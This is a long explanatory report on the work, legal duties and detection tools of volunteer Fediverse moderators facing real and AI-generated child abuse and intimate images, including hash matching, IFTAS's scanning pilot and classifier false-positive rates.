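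### Does AI move this work onto volunteers?

Generative AI makes work for volunteer moderators in general. According to Hof, IFTAS's 2026 survey identified automated spam campaigns and generative-AI agents as moderators' main challenges. Gilbert (2026) writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that the launch of ChatGPT gave Reddit moderators the new and "grueling" job of keeping AI-written posts out. Gilbert studies online communities and helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history.

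Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and credits volunteers with part of the difference. The comparison can't show how large that part is, since people use these sites for different purposes. Experience moderating AI-written text applies only partly to images of abuse. Moderators who find suspected CSAM can't show it to colleagues or discuss it for a week, as history moderators can with a suspicious answer.

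Nobody seems to have measured how much time generated abuse images take volunteers. Roth and Lai's group interviews with Fediverse developers and moderators focused on spam and coordinated manipulation. All 80 files that IFTAS reported in its pilot showed real victims and none was AI-generated, but the scanner looked only for known images.

The case for extra work is therefore an inference from how the procedure works. A missing hash match adds work only on servers that use matching, but extra variants mean more files to check on any server. Doubt about whether a real child is involved adds little work if the volunteer follows IFTAS's advice and reports the image anyway, though it may make the experience worse. Images of adults probably require the most extra judgement, because they can lead to disputes over likeness that ordinary photographs don't.

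It is also misleading to say that AI "moves" this work onto volunteers on servers where they have always done everything. The clearest documented shift of this work onto volunteers happened because IFTAS could no longer afford to run its service, not because of AI. During the pilot, IFTAS reviewed the matches for the eight services, filed the reports with NCMEC and kept the evidence that the law required. When it closed the service, the administrators had to do those jobs themselves again.

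## What does the law ask of a small operator?

In the US, the UK and the EU, server operators have to deal with CSAM once they know it is there, however few members the server has. Being small mostly reduces other duties, such as scanning uploads or handling formal appeals. Countries differ most over sexual images of invented children. In England a photorealistic one has the same legal status as a photograph, whereas in the US some count as free speech.

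### Reporting CSAM in the US

Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, American services must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. The section has no exception for volunteers or non-profits. A service's size affects only the maximum fine, which for a first offence is $600,000 for a service with fewer than 100 million monthly users and $850,000 for a larger one. A court can impose the fine only if the service knowingly and wilfully failed to report, so a volunteer who honestly misjudges a borderline image is unlikely to be fined.

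This section of the law doesn't require anyone to search for CSAM. One reason is constitutional. If the government made companies search, judges could treat them as agents of the police, who normally need a warrant, and defendants could have the evidence thrown out. Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endangered prosecutions when it faulted a major platform for "doing little to block" CSAM and settled the case. A volunteer who chooses on her own to scan uploads is making a private search, which doesn't raise this problem.

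After reporting abuse material, a service of any size must preserve it for one year. In 2024, Congress extended the period from 90 days and told services to store the material in line with the federal government's cybersecurity framework. A company can give this job to a security team. If the woman with the 80-member server lives in the US, she has to keep illegal images secure for twelve months, perhaps with only a rented server and a laptop.

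### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

For images of adults, the main US duty comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which also covers images of identifiable children. Its rules for platforms, which the FTC enforces, took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must give people a way to request removal of intimate images shared without their consent, whether "real or fake" (FTC, 2026). After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

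The Take It Down Act's platform rules apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content. FTC guidance lists social media, messaging, image-sharing and gaming services as examples. Most Fediverse servers and hobby forums fit that description, though a private server for one family might not serve the public. Broadband and email providers are exempt, but non-profits are not, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The FTC can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

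A valid request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was shared without consent. A volunteer doesn't have to be sure that a generated image depicts the requester, because the Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. But someone could use a false request to take down a harmless picture, and the Act gives the person who posted it no formal way to object.

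The deadline is harder for one person to meet than for a company. If a request arrives on Friday evening while the only administrator is away camping, the deadline still passes on Sunday evening. Wiley also notes that the FTC's chairman told platforms to give each request an identifying number, which goes beyond the text of the Act. A volunteer could do this by numbering emails, but she would need to know about the instruction.

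*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that it is also unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies. Software can easily match files with exactly the same contents, but saving a picture in another format changes the file without changing what people see. Variants of a generated image are probably not identical copies, so if someone posts 40 fakes of the same woman, she may have to point out each one. Because each Fediverse server stores its own copy, she would also have to send a request to every server that has one.

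The FTC began by sending letters. Orrick reports that on 11 May 2026 it reminded at least 15 leading technology companies of the deadline, and that on 20 May it warned a dozen companies it didn't name that they appeared to be breaking the law, without making a formal finding against them. In September the FTC asked people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit. There seems to be no public record of an FTC lawsuit against a volunteer-run service under the Act. Any such lawsuit would probably start with a complaint from someone whose request went unanswered, so a working contact address may be a small operator's best protection.

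### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can see what other users post, if the service has a significant number of British users, targets the British market or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in Britain. It has no general exemption for small services or non-profits. Since March 2025, even a hobby forum has needed a written assessment of the risk that illegal content will appear on it.

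Mai and colleagues explain that services must take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, which include CSAM and NCII, and must take such content down once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes that describe suitable measures. A service that follows the codes counts as compliant, and one that uses another method must be able to show that the method works. In the first codes, from December 2024, Ofcom expected even small, low-risk services to name a person responsible for dealing with illegal content, remove it swiftly and give users a way to complain.

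Hash matching for CSAM was a measure for only some services:

- services with more than 7 million monthly British users and at least a medium risk of CSAM images;
- services with more than 700,000 monthly British users and a high risk;
- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size.

A typical Mastodon server is far below the first two thresholds. The third can apply to one person running a small upload site, because Ofcom judged such services dangerous even without a large audience. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a similar measure for intimate images of adults, so operators should check the current codes before relying on the 2024 thresholds.

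The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom must act proportionately and is very unlikely to demand millions from a forum with no income, but the figure has frightened people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists forums on parenting, green living and Linux gaming among those that closed because of the Act. According to the EFF, the Hamster Forum announced in March 2025 that it would shut its message boards, and it directed its members to Instagram.

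The EFF uses these closures to argue against mandatory age checks. But the Hamster Forum announced its closure as the illegal-content duties began, months before the main age-check rules took effect, so the paperwork and liability for illegal content more likely explain it. The operators closed as a precaution, without any finding against them, so their decisions show how hobbyists saw the Act rather than how Ofcom would have treated them.

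Ofcom's early enforcement had other targets. It investigated file-sharing services over CSAM and reported in October 2025 that two of them had introduced hash matching and four had blocked visitors from Britain. It also fined an American message board £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. The board had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it.

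### The EU's current rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts small firms from some duties. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that the law treats each Fediverse server as a separate platform. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets is therefore usually exempt from the extra duties on platforms, such as running an internal appeals system. Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) notes that small firms are also exempt from Article 28, which requires platforms to protect minors' privacy and safety.

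Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the duties that matter most when someone posts CSAM apply to hosts of every size. A host must give people a way to report illegal content and give users reasons when it removes their posts. If it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must tell the authorities. It is normally not liable for what users upload unless it knows about an illegal image and doesn't act quickly. The DSA doesn't require hosts to monitor everything on their servers.

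### The dispute over the KIDS Act

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would end much of this relief. The EU KIDS Act is mainly about children's access to online services rather than abuse images, but the same volunteers would have to comply with it. It would bar children under 13 from having social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use only a "mini account" set up by a parent, for at most an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Older teenagers could open their own accounts, with protective settings until they turned 18.

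Galissaire explains that the protective rules would apply to each user unless the service had established through an age check that the user was an adult. A volunteer would therefore have to check the ages of adult members or treat them as minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports fines of up to 6%. If that means a share of turnover, as under the DSA, a server that receives €500 a year in donations would be fined at most €30. Its administrator would worry more about an order to comply or shut down.

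The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the plan as a response to the risks minors face on these services and a way to replace differing national rules with one EU-wide age limit. Hof (2026), in *The Platform, Singular*, quotes the Commission's reason for including small and micro firms: "they may equally provide harms to minors". The Commission concedes that it can't estimate the cost for the small providers that the earlier rules spared.

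The Commission's concern about harm has some basis. The Stanford researchers found known CSAM on volunteer-run servers in 2023, and a stranger can contact a child on a server whether or not it sells advertising. But age checks on one server wouldn't stop abuse images arriving from another. The proposal would address contact and excessive use more directly than the CSAM reports that take up a moderator's evening.

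Hof mainly objects that server operators couldn't comply. Article 12(3) requires that, by default, strangers can't see what a minor shares. Instagram can do this because Meta controls the app and all the servers. But suppose a 16-year-old on the Fediverse posts a photograph for 30 approved followers on 12 servers. Her administrator can refuse to show it to anyone else, but the photograph is now on machines that belong to other people, and the proposal forbids the administrator to tell them that the account is a minor's. Hof also argues that volunteers currently have no access to the certified age-check systems the proposal requires.

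IFTAS bases its case on proportionality, the principle in the EU treaties that a measure shouldn't go further than its aim requires, and takes no position on whether age limits are a good idea. It argues that most volunteer servers aren't "enterprises", which EU law defines as organisations engaged in economic activity. It says operators want to comply, since template legal policies and regulatory guidance were the two resources they requested most in its 2026 survey. About a third of the surveyed services host their servers in Germany and 12.7% in France, so many can't avoid EU law by ignoring it.

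IFTAS asks for permanent exemptions for small registered non-profits and for non-commercial services run by volunteers. The second exemption matters more, because most volunteer services have no legal organisation that could register. IFTAS also asks lawmakers to shield people who write open-source server software from liability for what other people do with it. The weakness of the exemptions is that they would also cover careless administrators, because a service's funding is a poor guide to how well it is run.

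IFTAS also proposes letting parents restrict apps on a child's device, so that thousands of servers don't each have to check ages. That would be much cheaper, but it would work only partly, because people can open most Fediverse servers in an ordinary web browser. In a joint statement that the Social Web Foundation (2026) published on 1 December, Mastodon and many other projects instead call for lawmakers to drop the account ban, the rules on parents' accounts and the duty on app stores to rate every app and enforce the ratings. They say the parental accounts would give large companies information about families and force small servers to collect data they don't want. Hof sees the difference over app stores as one of lobbying tactics rather than a contradiction. Still, if lawmakers removed the app stores' duties entirely, the system IFTAS prefers would be harder to build.

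None of this is law yet. Smalley notes that the proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission's feedback period ended on 26 November 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* promised Parliament and the member states a summary of the responses.

### Which generated images are illegal

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and, as Mai and colleagues explain, photorealistic AI images, which it calls "pseudo-photographs". Cartoons, drawings and other non-realistic images fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has a narrower test. A "prohibited image" must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show particular kinds of sexual content. Some drawings are therefore legal even though a photorealistic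 picture of the same scene would not be.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor in a sexual situation. The Court had earlier allowed bans on real child abuse images because making them harms a child, and it reasoned that making a purely virtual image harms nobody in that way. The government argued that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones, but the Court held that this didn't justify banning lawful speech. The ruling did not protect images of an actual, identifiable child or obscene images.

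Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene depictions of minors, whether or not the child exists. Judges decide what is obscene with a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). They ask whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that the work appeals to prurient interest, whether the work is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from an image alone whether it is obscene.

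The 2003 law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real minors, but not drawings or cartoons. *Ashcroft* makes it doubtful how far prosecutors can use this provision against fully synthetic images that aren't obscene. That may affect few cases, since a photorealistic image of child sexual abuse is likely to be obscene anyway. The doubt matters more for images that are sexualised but not explicit.

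| Generated image | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable real child, photorealistic | Illegal if indecent | Illegal if sexually explicit |
| Invented child, photorealistic | Illegal if indecent | Illegal if obscene, otherwise doubtful |
| Invented child, cartoon or drawing | Illegal if it meets the "prohibited image" test | Illegal if obscene |
| Identifiable adult, without consent | Illegal to make or share | Illegal to publish, with conditions |

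American states add their own laws, which vary. Both countries also have some offences against making or supplying tools built for abuse, though in the US these are state laws. In the EU, a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise realistic sexual images of children, but lets them exempt people who make fully synthetic ones only for private use and with no risk of spreading them. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images of adults when this is likely to cause serious harm.

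### An image from another country

Suppose a man in Leeds runs a Mastodon server for 150 members of a cycling club. One member follows an account on a server in Ohio, and that account posts a photorealistic sexual image of a child. The caption describes it as entirely AI-generated. The Leeds server automatically fetches a copy, and the member reports the image.

The volunteer can make the first decision quickly. The image looks like a photograph, so its caption makes no difference under English law, and he can hide it from his members and report it to the IWF or the police. If it were a drawing, he might not be able to tell whether it met the "prohibited image" test, but he could still remove it because he is free to refuse lawful content too.

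It is less clear whether he has already committed an offence. English law gives a defence to a person who receives an image that neither he nor anyone acting for him requested, as long as he doesn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Here the software requested the file because a member had followed an account, and no court seems to have decided whether that counts as a request on the administrator's behalf. He also has a defence for the time before he had seen the image or had reason to suspect what it was, but that time ended when the member reported it.

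Then he has to decide whether to keep a copy as evidence. IFTAS advises administrators to preserve first and delete later, but the "unreasonable time" defence gets weaker each day he keeps the file. A separate defence covers acts necessary to prevent or investigate crime, and he would have to prove that it applied. The safest course is probably to contact the police that day, follow their instructions about the file and write down what he did and when. The American one-year rule doesn't help him, because it applies to services that have to report to NCMEC.

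If the operator rents a server in Germany, the copy is on German soil, so German law may apply to it as well as the law where he lives. If another company stores his server's pictures for faster delivery, a third country's law could apply too.

Because the same picture looks like a photograph of a real child, the administrator in Ohio should treat it as apparent CSAM and report it to NCMEC, even though the poster may later claim the protection of *Ashcroft*. Her duty would be less clear for a cartoon, because the federal reporting requirement doesn't list the obscenity offence that covers drawings. She may have no obligation to report one, even if posting it was a crime, but she is still free to delete it.

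If she does neither, British rules give the volunteer in Leeds little help. The Online Safety Act may not cover her server if it has few British users, and even if it does, it may be hard to enforce. Bassill, in *The federation problem*, imagines Ofcom writing to a volunteer in Oregon who has no British revenue and no legal team, and argues that it would have almost nothing to act against. American authorities could do more, as the FBI's reported seizure of a Mastodon server's domain in November 2026 suggests, but they would need an image that is illegal in the US. Until they act, the volunteer in Leeds can block the server and warn other administrators.

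## Can hash matching find generated images?

Hash matching finds copies of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abuse material. It can find a generated image only after a hotline has assessed and listed it. In the main test on volunteer-run servers, IFTAS scanned 1.86 million files and found no generated images. That is weaker evidence of their absence than it sounds, because matching would have missed any that weren't yet listed.

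### Turning a picture into a code

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains a simple method called average hashing. Software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a grid and calculates the average brightness of each square. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average for the whole picture and 0 for the others. These digits, in order, are the picture's hash, which has 64 digits in the standard version.

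A four-by-four grid gives only 16 digits, few enough to check by hand. Suppose the picture is a holiday photograph of a white boat on dark water. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), its squares might look like this:

| Part of the picture | Brightness of its four squares | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Upper sky | 210, 215, 220, 205 | 1111 |
| Lower sky | 190, 200, 180, 185 | 1111 |
| Boat, with water on both sides | 70, 230, 225, 60 | 0110 |
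| Water, with the boat's reflection | 50, 55, 154, 45 | 0000 |

The average is just under 156, so the code is 1111 1111 0110 0000. The reflection, at 154, is slightly too dark to count as 1.

Suppose someone saves a smaller copy of the picture. Shrinking it blends neighbouring pixels and raises the reflection's square from 154 to 157, which is enough to change its digit to 1. The other 15 digits stay the same. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ, called the Hamming distance.

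| Picture | Code | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1111 1111 0110 0000 | 0 |
| Smaller copy | 1111 1111 0110 0010 | 1 |
| New AI-generated picture of the same boat, seen from above | 0001 0110 1110 0100 | 7 |
| Photograph of a fruit bowl | 1001 0110 0010 1101 | 8 |

Two unrelated codes match in about half their digits by chance, so if two codes differ in 7 or 8 of 16 digits, the software has found no resemblance. If the original were on a hash list and a service flagged anything within two digits of an entry, the service would flag the smaller copy and ignore the last two pictures. A real service compares every upload with every entry on its list in the same way.

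### Exact hashes, PhotoDNA and PDQ

An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on the bytes in the file, not on what the picture looks like. The smaller copy of the boat would get a completely different exact hash, and the IWF explains that changing even one pixel has the same effect. But when two exact hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, so false positives are very rare.

However, copies rarely stay identical. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, note that file-sharing services often change a file's format. When software fails to recognise such a copy, another person has to look at the abuse. The researchers, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, conservatively estimated that this happened hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian policing alone.

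The two best-known perceptual hashes are PhotoDNA and PDQ. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find CSAM, and Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations. PhotoDNA divides a picture into squares, as in the boat example, but measures how strong the edges are in each one. Meta released its own hash, PDQ, as open-source software in 2019. PDQ describes a picture as a combination of waves of light and dark and produces a code of 256 digits.

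Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. After they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched the originals, and they called the results for resized and converted images near perfect. PDQ performed worse the more the visible picture changed. Ofcom similarly concluded that perceptual hashes in general work well despite everyday changes to files, but that no known method is free of errors.

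Both hotlines' lists combine exact and perceptual hashes. The IWF has used MD5 and PhotoDNA. According to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*, an entry in a directory of child-protection technology, the platform holds MD5, SHA-1 and PhotoDNA hashes from NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and companies can use them for free.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the largest difference that still counts as a match. In the boat example, 137 of the 65,536 possible codes differ from the original by at most two digits, so a picture with a random code would have about a 1 in 480 chance of matching by accident. With a threshold of four digits, the software would recognise copies that had been altered more heavily, but the chance of an accidental match would rise to about 1 in 26.

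Longer codes make such accidental matches much rarer. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of PDQ's 256 digits on average, and its developers recommend treating a difference of 30 or less as a confident match. But many photographs share patterns, such as a bright top and a dark bottom, and Ofcom shows two quite different pictures with the same hash under another method.

A longer hash list also produces more false matches. The IWF's list had about 3 million image hashes at the end of 2025. If software wrongly matched only one pair of pictures in ten million, checking uploads against the whole list would still produce, on average, about one false match for every three harmless uploads. A usable threshold therefore has to allow far fewer errors than one in ten million.

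*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested PDQ on pictures that the researchers had deliberately altered. Loosening the threshold raised the share of altered copies that PDQ traced to their originals from 48.1% to 55.9%, but it also raised the number of wrong matches from 134 to 2,565.

On a small service, someone has to open each flagged picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends that people review possible matches by hand because different pictures can have matching hashes. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* says services should have people check a larger share of matches when they set matching to catch more, or when nobody has verified the hashes on the list. A company can hire reviewers to make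 up for a loose threshold, as Amazon did when its scan produced more than a million false positives. A strict threshold is usually better for a volunteer working alone, because even a false alarm means opening a picture she expects to show child abuse.

### Why a new image has no match

A perceptual hash describes the arrangement of light and dark in one picture and contains no information about who or what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger shouldn't match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers might.

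This is why the new picture of the boat in the table is almost as far from the original as the fruit bowl is. Similarly, a child's photographs may appear on a hash list hundreds of times, but a new generated image of that child in a different scene would normally match none of them. If the image shows an invented child, the list contains no photographs of that child.

Hash systems are highly effective for known material but cannot detect anything that nobody has hashed, according to Ramachandran (2026) in *CaseLinker*, a paper about software for child exploitation investigators. David Wright described the same limit in StopNCII, a service run by his British charity that lets adults hash intimate images of themselves. If an image is synthetic or entirely different, "the hash is not going to trap it", he said in The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025).

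Hash lists also grow only as fast as people can assess images. *All-time hash data* reports that the IWF's trained assessors reviewed 514,831 abuse images and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 were new to its list. Someone with an image model can make a new picture in seconds, and each picture that differs enough from the last needs its own entry. More assessors would help with widely circulated material but would do little about an image that its maker posts once on one server.

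### Where hashing still works

Wright's remark is true only of fakes that nobody has hashed yet. If an offender posts a generated image on a large platform and a hotline adds its hash to a list, a Mastodon server that checks uploads against that list can flag the image when another account posts it on the server.

Hash matching is more useful the more often people repost generated images. Known photographs of abuse circulate for decades. Generated images may circulate less, because anyone who wants another can make one, but a fake of a particular woman may spread quickly among people who know her. There seems to be no published measurement of how often either kind of generated image is reposted.

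Adult victims can start the process themselves through StopNCII. It computes a hash on the victim's own device and shares only the hash with participating companies, so nobody at the charity that runs it has to see the picture. NCMEC runs a similar service for images of people under 18, called Take It Down, which accepts generated images as well as photographs and is separate from the US Act of the same name. The main weakness is that victims need a copy of the fake, and many learn that it exists only after other people have seen it. Adam Dodge, who founded the advocacy group End Technology-Enabled Abuse, told The Star that relying on hashes from victims leaves them with the burden of reporting.

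Ofcom has nevertheless made hash matching part of its response to deepfakes. Its *Statement* (2026), published in May, adopted a measure proposed the year before, which recommends that certain services use matching to find intimate images of adults. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms that by the end of the month they should have hash matching that covers explicit AI-generated deepfakes, or show that their other systems work. Matching can find only fakes that are already on a list, so a platform that relied on it alone would still publish each new fake at least once.

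Hashing can also catch AI edits of photographs that are already listed. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes offenders using AI to alter existing abuse images as well as to make new ones. If an edit leaves most of the picture unchanged, the hash may change only slightly and stay within the threshold, but an edit that rebuilds the whole scene produces a picture that is new for matching purposes. A match on a lightly edited picture comes from the original photograph, so it doesn't show that anyone used AI.

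Matching can also find the photographs that people feed into AI tools. Many of NCMEC's AI-related reports from 2025 concern a user who gave an AI service an existing abuse file. If the file is on a hash list, the service can block it before its model produces anything. This helps companies that run models on their own machines, but a Mastodon server receives only what the user posts, not the source photograph.

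### How hotlines list generated images

Hotlines don't appear to keep separate hash lists for realistic generated images. The IWF puts them on its ordinary Hash List because British law treats them as photographs. It also records whether an image is AI-generated, along with details such as the child's estimated age, but doesn't say whether services see that label when they get a match. The NCMEC platform has a second list for "exploitative" images, which also isn't specific to AI.

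The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a separate list of web addresses that host cartoons and other non-photographic images, with 465 entries at the end of 2025. Companies can use it to block pages, but not to check files that members upload. However, the IWF's hash total includes 8,988 prohibited images and videos, the legal category for non-photographic material, so a service that matches uploads might still recognise some drawings.

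A combined list suits volunteers fairly well. Moderators who get a match on a realistic image should report it whether or not AI made it, and a separate "AI" label might lead them to treat it as less urgent. The drawback is that countries have different laws on images of children who don't exist. The IWF says its grading is compatible with the law in the US and several other countries, but American law on fully synthetic images is unsettled. An American administrator could therefore get a match on an image whose legal status is unclear, though they can still delete it.

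The IWF confirmed 15,092 realistic generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if all of them are on the Hash List, they make up less than 0.5% of its 3,224,085 entries. The true share may be somewhat higher, because analysts probably recorded some generated images as photographs. Mislabeling doesn't affect matching, since the software compares codes, not labels.

### The IFTAS pilot

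IFTAS offered a shared scanning service because few volunteers can run one alone. IFTAS (2023) planned to host a commercial-grade matching system and let servers opt in by sending it their images and videos. The resulting pilot, the Content Classification Service, ran for 26 weeks.

Eight services took part, with roughly 450,000 accounts in total, 30,000 of them active each month. The smallest had fewer than ten accounts and the largest more than 100,000. Some let anyone join, while others required approval or an invitation. Each service automatically notified IFTAS when its active users wrote or interacted with a post, and these notifications covered 3.9 million posts. About 1.55 million of the posts had media attached, and IFTAS's software retrieved 1.86 million files and compared their hashes with several databases. Technical failures affected about one file in 300.

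When the software found a match or a near match, a person at IFTAS reviewed the file. IFTAS then sent NCMEC 53 reports covering 80 files, or 4.29 files per 100,000. All 80 showed real victims, and none was AI-generated, drawn or otherwise fictional.

IFTAS reported one file for every 49,000 posts, a much lower rate than the one known image for every 2,900 posts that Stanford researchers found in their 2023 scan. The pilot covered only services that had volunteered for scanning, and IFTAS points out that these are unlikely to be the ones where offenders feel safest. The two scans also used different samples and were more than a year apart, so the lower rate doesn't show that abuse material became less common on the Fediverse.

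IFTAS estimated that the Fediverse's 1.6 billion posts include "many tens of thousands" of copies of known CSAM. Applying the pilot's rate to that total gives about 33,000. IFTAS thinks the real number is probably much higher because of which services took part in the pilot.

Some of the accounts that IFTAS found were advertising or selling material before moving their customers to an encrypted service. IFTAS thinks the owners believed nobody on Mastodon could detect them. Moderators normally learn about a post when a member reports it, but a buyer won't report a seller's direct message. Automatic matching finds only known images, but it is valuable here because no volunteer would otherwise have seen these files.

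IFTAS also found in its pilot that hash databases from hotlines such as NCMEC and Project Arachnid, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs, were far more effective than those from commercial providers. It saw only a handful of false positives, and the vast majority came from the commercial databases. The hotlines' checking procedures are a likely reason, since several trained people look at an image before NCMEC lists it. Ofcom notes that outsiders often can't find out why an entry is on a list, because it may be illegal to keep or view the original image. A volunteer choosing a database therefore has to judge it mostly by who compiled it. IFTAS said it would have used fewer databases if the pilot had continued.

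IFTAS hasn't said how many matched files its reviewers left unreported because they couldn't classify them. The databases therefore matched at least the 80 reported files correctly, and possibly more.

### Why the pilot found no generated images

One explanation is that the eight services received little or no generated CSAM. Another is that they received some, but the images were too new to be on any list. Both could be true, and the pilot can't distinguish between them.

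The pilot supports the first explanation less than its 1.86 million files suggest. Those files show how rare listed material was, but only the 80 matches are evidence of how much of that material was generated. About 1% of the still images that the IWF confirmed in 2025 were AI-generated. If the same share applied to the pilot's matches, the expected number of generated files would be 0.8, and IFTAS would have had about a 45% chance of finding none. Even if the share were nearly 4%, it would find none about one time in twenty. These calculations treat the 80 files as independent, but several often came in one report, which makes the result even less informative.

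IFTAS may also have misjudged some files, since its reviewers probably don't know the victims as well as IWF analysts do. The files the reviewers couldn't classify might also include generated images.

More recent figures from Google suggest that a search can find a larger share of generated images if it doesn't depend on knowing which images are AI-generated. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reports that Google ran classifiers over the files in its reports to NCMEC and tagged roughly 50,000 as likely AI-generated in 30 days, about 6% of the files analysed. If 6% of the pilot's matches had been generated, IFTAS would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none. But Google published no error rate for these tags, its services differ greatly from a Mastodon server, and its figures date from at least a year after the pilot. The comparison gives reason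 to doubt that the pilot's zero reflects all abuse material, but it doesn't show how much generated material the eight services received.

A hash matcher may find few generated images because its lists lack them or because the services host few. To tell which, researchers could run a classifier on the same posts. People legally allowed to view CSAM would then review what the classifier flagged, plus a random sample of what it didn't, to estimate how much it missed. If they found many generated images that the matcher had missed, the lists would be inadequate. If they found almost none in a large enough sample, the services probably hosted few.

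In a cheaper test, a scanning service could keep only the hashes of all the files it checked and compare them with the hotlines' lists again a year later. New matches would reveal images that were on the servers before they were on the lists. Since hotlines also add old photographs, researchers would need to know which new entries were AI-generated, which the IWF already records. The test would still miss images that never reached a hotline. It would also require keeping hashes of harmless pictures, and Ofcom warns that the hash of a personal image can count as personal data.

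IFTAS can no longer run this test on data from its own pilot. When it closed the service, it deleted everything except the reported material and related records, which it had to keep for the police for a year. That was the right decision for people's privacy, but somebody would have to collect new data to run the test.

### Why the service closed

IFTAS wrote in its *January 2025 Update* (2025) that scanning was its most expensive project and that it had applied for funding specifically for it. It didn't find enough money. According to an issue of the Fediverse Report, IFTAS then shut down most of its services, including scanning, the biggest of them.

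IFTAS hasn't published a breakdown of its costs, but computing the hashes was probably a small part. Dalins and colleagues could hash most images with PDQ in about 0.08 seconds each on a laptop. At that speed, one laptop would hash all 1.86 million files in about 41 hours. IFTAS also had to retrieve files continuously, pay for cloud servers, have people review the matches, submit reports and store illegal material securely. A service has to do much of that work even if it reports only about three files a week, as the pilot did.

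IFTAS kept the code and says it will restart the service if it gets the chance. Meanwhile, volunteers can look to other matching tools, such as Image Intercept, which is made for smaller sites. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) recommends it to administrators. The tool blocks uploads of listed files, so a new generated image would still get through.

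## Which other tools can a small service use?

Unlike hash matching, a classifier can flag an image that no hotline has assessed. But on most small services, nearly all of its flags would be wrong, and a volunteer would have to open the flagged images to check them. Volunteers can also use free matching services, open-source review software and shared lists of servers to block.

### How often a classifier would be right

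Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 images a day, about as many files as IFTAS's pilot checked across its eight services. Suppose also that 4.29 in every 100,000 images show abuse, the rate at which the pilot reported files, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless images. The 90% and 0.5% rates are illustrative.

The 10,000 daily images would include an average of about 0.43 abuse images. The classifier would catch an average of 0.39 a day and also flag about 50 harmless images, so only about one flag in 130 would be right. Over the pilot's 26 weeks, reviewers would have opened roughly 9,100 harmless images to find about 70 that showed abuse.

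IFTAS's rate covers only images already on a hash list, but a classifier is also meant to find unlisted ones. Nobody knows how many unlisted images there are. If they were as common as the listed ones, about one flag in 66 would be correct.

The result depends heavily on what the classifier checks and how cautiously someone sets it:

| Illustrative case | Images checked | Abuse images | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
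|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 50 | 1 in 130 |
| Every image, stricter setting | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| Every image, on a site with far more abuse | 10,000 | 13 | 11.7 | 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Only images that members reported | 100 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 in 10 |

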